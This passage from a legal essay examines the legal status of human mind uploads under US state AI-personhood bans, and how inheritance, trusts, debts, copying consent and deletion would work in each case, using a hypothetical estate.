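Utah's statute, in force since May 2024, closes that gap. Courts, the legislature and other governmental bodies may not grant or "recognize" legal personhood in anything on its list. The list includes artificial intelligence, which the chapter doesn't define, although Alexander and colleagues point to a definition in another Utah act of the same year. The last item is any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, where "human being" means a member of *Homo sapiens*. Software belongs to no taxonomic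 domain, so this item probably wouldn't cover an upload. The statute would still bar personhood for an upload that counted as "artificial intelligence" or an "inanimate object". *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenges the statute as vague and unconstitutional, and an upload's lawyers could try the same argument.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a 2025 bill, defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computation. Almost any reading of this definition would cover an upload, though its lawyer might argue that an emulation performs those functions rather than simulating them. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, so evidence of consciousness could not help an upload's case. Under the bill, an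 upload could not marry, own property or serve as a company director. The legislature's web page for the bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, lists it as still in a House committee.

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, object that the definition could cover neural implants that restore memory in people with Alzheimer's disease. They ask whether a patient whose thinking partly depends on AI would become partly AI, which reverses Muzyka's prosthesis argument. If Ohio doesn't want an implant to take away a patient's right to marry, it may have to decide how much of a brain a machine can replace before the patient counts as AI.

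In April 2026, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*. The vote was 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The same site's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* reports that the governor signed the bill. An upload that counts as AI therefore cannot have legal identity under Tennessee law, because legal identity is the status of a natural person.

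Other states have considered similar measures. Missouri's *HB 721* (2025) repeats Utah's list almost exactly, and an Oklahoma bill of 2026, as BillTrack50 summarises it, resembles Idaho's section. North Dakota considered a ban in 2023 but passed only a general definition of "person" for interpreting its statutes. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky representative proposed in September 2026 that AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. Liebman found that proponents of the Idaho and Utah bills shared a conservative political and religious outlook. The Kentucky sponsor is a Democrat, and her concern about liability is close to Chesterman's, so opposition to AI personhood now extends beyond the group Liebman described.

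### Someone who already had rights

Unlike other software, an upload can respond to these laws by claiming to continue someone who already had rights. It is then asking the state to keep respecting a person it has recognised since birth. Alexander and colleagues note that international law tightly restricts a state's power to revoke a human being's legal identity. If the upload is the same human being, Utah's ban on recognition amounts to revocation. A federal court might then have to consider whether Utah had deprived a person of liberty or property without due process, which the US Constitution forbids.

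The reply depends on a claim the state would dispute, that the upload is the original. As under the German and Thai codes, a court would first have to accept this claim. A living original would still have those rights and would have lost nothing.

If the original person died during the scan, the upload could object that the rule ending a person's rights at death was written for people who could not continue in another form. This is a respectable argument for changing the rule, but a judge would probably leave the change to the legislature.

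The reply is strongest when a patient's neurons are replaced gradually. The patient begins as a member of *Homo sapiens* with full rights, returns to the same family after each operation, and might never meet the legal test for death. To apply its ban, a state would have to identify which operation turned the patient into artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and the patient could contest that claim in court.

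## Property, inheritance, copying and deletion under each position

The legal status of an upload determines who gets the original person's money. Suppose Ana has assets of $500,000, debts of $100,000 and a will leaving everything to her son. A company scans her brain and starts an upload. Her body dies, and a month later the company starts a second copy. After her debts are paid, $400,000 is at stake, leaving aside tax and costs.

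| Status of the upload | Does an estate open? | Who holds the net $400,000? | Position of the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana herself | No | The upload | Shares the money as Ana, or claims part of it as someone new |
| A separate person | Yes | The son | Starts with nothing, like the first |
| Property | Yes | The son, who may also inherit the upload | Belongs to the son or the company |

### Who inherits

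Muzyka writes that if an upload is the same person as its dying original, it takes over the original's rights, fortune and debts. There would probably be no inheritance proceedings, because the same person would still exist. Muzyka thinks this would suit chief executives and scientists, but it would suit their heirs less well. Ana's son might never inherit, since software need not grow old.

If the upload is a separate person, Ana's executor pays her creditors and gives the son what is left. The upload owns none of the money, even though it remembers earning it. Its best argument for a share might be that it is Ana's descendant, as Muzyka suggests for an upload that lives alongside its original. Many American states let a child born after a will was signed claim a share, but a court would first have to accept that starting a program counts as a birth.

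If the upload is property and Ana owned it, "everything" in her will includes it. If she had only a subscription, the son may inherit only a contract with the company. If Ana had died owing more than she had saved, her executor might have had to sell an upload she owned to pay the bank.

### Two kinds of certificate

A registrar would normally record Ana's death, so the upload would need a way around the death certificate. Rothblatt (2012) offers two in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*. First, a court could cancel the certificate retroactively. She defines death as the irreversible end of all brain function, and argues that someone whose consciousness was stored in a mindfile and later reawakened never died. She says a person with a mechanical brain should count as alive, just as a person with a mechanical heart does. Second, the law could accept the death and treat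 the revived person as newly born outside a womb, with a new birth certificate or a "beingness certificate".

Rothblatt seems content with either cancelling Ana's death certificate or issuing a new birth certificate, but the choice determines who gets $400,000. Cancellation gives the money to the upload, while a new birth certificate leaves it with Ana's son. Late cancellation would be especially awkward if he had already spent the money on a house. Courts have some experience with missing people who are declared dead and then come home, but those people return in their own bodies. Rothblatt's definition also weakens her position, because all function in Ana's brain has ended for good and only what Rothblatt calls the "upper" functions have resumed in software.

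Under an earlier proposal, the son would at least have had some warning. *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2008) describes a Terasem meeting at which Lori Rhodes, one of the organisers, suggested separate death certificates for reversible and irreversible cessation of life, and a certificate of revival. The government would suspend the person's social security number and restore it on their return. Rhodes was thinking of frozen bodies, and a registrar would have no good way of knowing which deaths were reversible.

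### Trusts for people who expect to return

Cryonics patients, who arrange to have their bodies or brains frozen after death, already face this problem, and some use trusts to get round it. The cryonics organisation Alcor offers its members a model trust. According to Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust*, most lawyers and financial planners would otherwise refuse the work or charge high fees.

The main difficulty is that a trust usually needs a beneficiary, and a dead person cannot be one. Levenberg (2011), in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, a talk he gave as a law student, looks for exceptions. He prefers to compare a frozen person to a frozen embryo, which a Tennessee court had placed in a category between persons and property, but he doubts that judges would accept this. He is more hopeful about comparing the frozen person to a child not yet conceived. A court can appoint someone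 to protect that child's possible interest in a trust, although the child cannot be the only beneficiary. A third option is an ordinary trust for the founder's descendants that ends if the founder is revived.

Lawyers who draft these trusts disagree about whether the revived person is legally the same person as the client. In Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024), the Arizona lawyer Mark House treats them as different people, partly because he thinks people cannot be beneficiaries of their own trusts. He names the revived person as sole beneficiary, which is hard to reconcile with Levenberg's analysis, and appoints a "trust protector" to decide whether a revival has happened. He does not try to reverse a death certificate because that "muddies the legal waters". Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner, regards the revived person as the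 same person. She often has the trust pay relatives or the cryonics facility in the meantime. She also makes clients define revival for themselves, and some would accept having their brain uploaded to a computer.

Ana could have used a trust of this kind to pay her son an income and later give the capital to her upload. Its main attraction is that it might work whether the upload was Ana or someone new. She would have had to state that an upload counted as a revival and specify which copy the trustee should pay. She would also have needed another lawyer, because House requires at least $500,000 for the trust.

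A trust cannot protect an upload that is property, because a thing cannot be a beneficiary. The nearest substitute would be something like a pet trust, but Levenberg points out that its trustee may choose to give up the money instead of carrying out the owner's wishes.

### Do debts follow the mind or the body?

*Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) tested what people think should happen to debts when a mind and body are separated. In one experiment, 300 Americans read about two women in comas after a car crash. Doctors swap their brains, and both recover. One of them owed $2,000 before the crash, as a loan, a charity pledge or a tax penalty, and participants chose how much to take from each woman's bank account. Of the 257 who thought somebody should pay, 50% took it all from the account belonging to the debtor's body, 21% took it all from the account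 belonging to the debtor's mind, and 9% split it equally.

The balance changed in a larger experiment with 1,500 adults, chosen to resemble the American population. In its scenario, a man convicted of cheating on his taxes swaps brains with another man before paying his fine or going to prison. The researchers analysed only the 77% of participants who understood that memories moved with the brain.

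| Obligation or privilege | Entirely with the mind | Entirely with the body |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the fine | 35% | 26% |
| Serving the prison sentence | 41% | 11% |
| Use of the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sharing a bed with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

Many of the others divided things between the two men. In a last experiment, Protzko and colleagues compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers. The professionals were more likely to make the body pay the fine, and 40% of them said the man was wherever his body was, compared with 32% of the public. The researchers suggest that people who enforce obligations for a living may prefer a test they can easily check.

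*When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) reports Protzko's view that the professionals' answers matter because lawyers may one day have to deal with uploads. The experiments are only indirect evidence of how lawyers would treat uploads, because both bodies survived and each mind kept its own brain, whereas Ana's body is dead and her brain destroyed. Someone who thinks debts follow the body might say the bank should collect from her estate, which is the ordinary rule for a dead debtor and also the result if her upload is a separate person. The professionals' answers therefore give some reason to expect Ana's lawyer and bank manager to side with her son.

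### Signing for the upload, and letting it sign

Ana would presumably have to accept the company's terms before the scan. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examine such a contract in the Amazon comedy series *Upload*. Nathan, the main character, accepts a company's terms of service while dying on a hospital trolley, and so gives up legal personhood and the ability to own property, make contracts or sue. His girlfriend controls the account, and the company owns whatever the uploads create.

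Marinotti and Lubin argue that current Californian law would uphold these terms. Unequal bargaining power alone does not defeat a standard-form contract there; the terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided. They think a court that did not see uploads as persons would not recognise mistreating them as harsh. The upload also could not sue if the company broke its own terms.

Their warning about pressure on dying customers is persuasive, but the contract would probably do less than they suggest. Under California's statute, courts judge unfairness as of the time when the parties made the contract, and Nathan was then a living person. People also normally cannot sign away their status as persons. If the upload is Ana, the clause resembles an agreement to become a slave, which American courts would not enforce. If the upload is someone else, Ana had no power to bind it. The company can safely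 rely on the clause only if the law already treats uploads as property, and then it hardly needs the clause.

A trust could enforce an upload's hosting contract even if the upload had no rights. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes Professor Simmons's similar proposal for cryonics, a "cryo-trust" that would be a party to the contract with the cryonics company and could sue the company centuries later.

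An upload without rights might still be able to make legal declarations for its living original. In *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Kauppi (2021) concludes that Finnish law would let people use an upload to declare their intent in their absence, except where it requires a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses. He compares the upload to a vending machine, whose owner agrees in advance to sell a drink to anyone who inserts the right coin. The upload could therefore accept many ordinary contracts, and perhaps express its original's wishes about medical treatment. It could not rewrite its original's will in its own favour, because a will in Finland needs the testator's own signature before two witnesses.

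An upload would be less predictable than the vending machine comparison suggests. In Kauppi's example, an upload takes out an expensive loan to pay the rent, unaware that the person it was copied from has agreed to renovate the landlord's summer cottage instead. He argues that the law should treat uploads as personal data, or "interactive documents", with no rights even if they were conscious, because they have never been alive. That reasoning assumes, without proving it, that a conscious upload has no life to protect, which is the point the other writers dispute.

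### When there are two Anas

The second copy has the same memories as the first and as good a claim to be Ana. In *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (Cato Unbound, 2018), the economist David Friedman asks whether a copy of a software person would own half of the original's property and be bound by the original's contracts. He also imagines a program that rents ten thousand computers just before an election and runs a copy of itself on each. He asks whether it would get ten thousand votes, and whether it would be mass suicide or mass murder if the program then had all but one of the copies shut down. Friedman extends the questions about property and obligations to human uploads, but does not claim to answer any of the questions he raises.

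An equal division would give each Ana $250,000 of the assets and $50,000 of the debts, or $200,000 net. If the same estate were divided equally among ten thousand copies, each would have $40 net. Debts need a stricter rule than assets, because otherwise Ana could give all her savings to one copy and all her debts to the other, and the bank would be unable to collect. Making every copy liable in full for all debts from before the split would prevent this.

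Rothblatt avoids the division by treating all the copies as one person. At the 2008 colloquium, according to Anissimov, she proposed that copies of a mind be "the same mind until proven differently", with one vote between them. The two Anas would then own a single $400,000 and owe a single $100,000, and Friedman's election plot would yield no extra votes. In 2012 she answered the objection that copies soon diverge by arguing that a person can be "of two minds" about something and still be one person, so disagreement between copies need not make them two. But a person who is of two minds eventually does one thing, while two copies can act on both sides of a disagreement, for example by selling the same house to different buyers on the same afternoon.

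Rothblatt proposes a "no fault" split, modelled on divorce, for copies that no longer want to be one person. The departing copy's lawyer would obtain certificates from psychologists that it had become sufficiently different, and it would probably receive the equivalent of a birth certificate. One copy could also start proceedings against another that was behaving self-destructively. Rothblatt doesn't say who would keep the money. Divorce law would divide it, perhaps giving each Ana $200,000. But if the departing copy were treated as a newborn, with no property, whichever copy applied first would lose everything, so both would have a reason to tolerate each other.

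Other writers would restrict the copies' rights instead. Kauppi would deny human rights to artificial minds altogether, in part because a woman with six copies could cast seven votes. In 2008 Gene Natale, who had judged one of Terasem's mock trials, presented a model code that would give artificial persons the rights of natural persons except the rights to vote, hold public office, bear arms or reproduce. His audience objected. Rothblatt's single vote would address the election problem while restricting the copies' rights much less.

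### Consent to the scan and consent to more copies

Even if Ana agreed to the scan, whether the company may start a second copy depends on the upload's legal status. If the upload is Ana, she can consent to the copy herself, before or after the scan. If the upload is a separate person, the company should need the upload's own permission, because Ana could not consent for it, just as she could not consent for an adult daughter. If the upload is property, its owner decides whether to allow the copy.

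The nearest existing law governs digital replicas and concerns only the person imitated. New York changed its rules in December 2025, and anyone making commercial use of a dead person's name, voice or likeness now needs prior consent from the heirs or executors if the likeness had commercial value, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). The law also protects dead performers against unauthorised replicas. Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note* adds that it took effect immediately and covers films, sound recordings and live musical performances. TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency* quotes the governor describing its purpose as preventing unauthorised commercial use of the dead.

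In June 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, McDermott reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). In September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

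Laws based on commercial value do little for someone like Ana, who was not famous. Arbel and Lopez (2025), in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, propose a default for everyone. Their national survey found broad support for family-controlled memorials and educational uses, but overwhelming opposition to commercial or political uses, even by relatives. They would have probate courts allow the first kind by default and the second only if the dead person had explicitly agreed. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the *California Law Review*, favours a narrower right based on property law. It notes that American law mostly ends a person's claims to privacy and dignity at death, but some property rights survive.

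None of this protects the replica, and replica law could be used against an upload. Suppose Ana had been a well-known singer. If her upload was legally someone else, its concerts might count as computer-generated performances in a dead woman's voice, in which case it would need her son's permission to perform.

If an upload agrees to be copied, both it and the copy will remember agreeing. Neither will have known which of the two it would turn out to be, and the copy may find itself in a worse position than it expected. Consent to being copied should therefore not count as consent to whatever happens to the copy afterwards, least of all to its deletion.

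### Deletion

If an upload is a separate person, deleting it is homicide. If it is property, Ana's son could erase her upload or stop paying for the server. Marinotti and Lubin (2024) note in *The Law Of The Upload* that the company in the series edits, resets or deletes its uploads according to their payment plans.

Muzyka imagines an upload that shares one identity with its comatose original and switches off the original's life support. He says this could count as suicide, as euthanasia or as discarding a faulty organ after a transplant.

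In *What if the Mindware Is Buggy*, Rothblatt holds that an original who ends their own mindclone does not commit murder, because the shared identity lives on, but that ending an independent beman is a form of murder. She admits that it seems ironic to give the more faithful copy less protection. She defends this by arguing that society gives people wide latitude to harm themselves and very little to harm others, which is why it rarely prosecutes a failed suicide but imprisons parents who try to kill a child. She has in mind a mindclone that has malfunctioned badly, and says its end must be painless. But her summary of the rule is broader, letting the original do to the mindclone whatever people may do to themselves, "and vice versa", which on its face would allow a healthy mindclone to end its original.

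Suppose that both of Ana's uploads count as Ana, and the first orders the company to delete the second, which begs to be left running. By Rothblatt's reasoning, Ana is only harming herself. The comparison with suicide fails here because the upload that would die has not chosen to. A better comparison is the man in Rothblatt's post who goes to prison for nearly suffocating his twin brother. If the public would heed a beman begging for its life, as Rothblatt expected, it should also heed a mindclone.

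The second copy could petition for a separate identity, but probably not in time to prevent its deletion. Rothblatt's default puts the burden of proof on the copy, and her comparable assessments last at least a year, while the company could delete the copy in seconds. A court could order the company to wait, but the copy would need standing to request that order, and it would not have standing until it won a separate identity. At the International Bar Association's 2003 meeting, the judge in a mock hearing refused BINA48 an injunction because of doubts about standing.

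A legislature could close this gap by forbidding deletion from the moment a copy objects until a court rules. The ban would have to cover the stored files as well as the running program, since Friedman asks whether it is murder to save a person to disk and never run them again. The law would also have to provide a guardian for any paused copy, because a paused copy cannot object.

The second copy could still lose its case if the psychologists found it too similar to Ana to be a separate person. Rothblatt's rule would then let the first copy delete it. A safer rule would protect any conscious copy that refuses to be deleted, whether or not it is a separate person.
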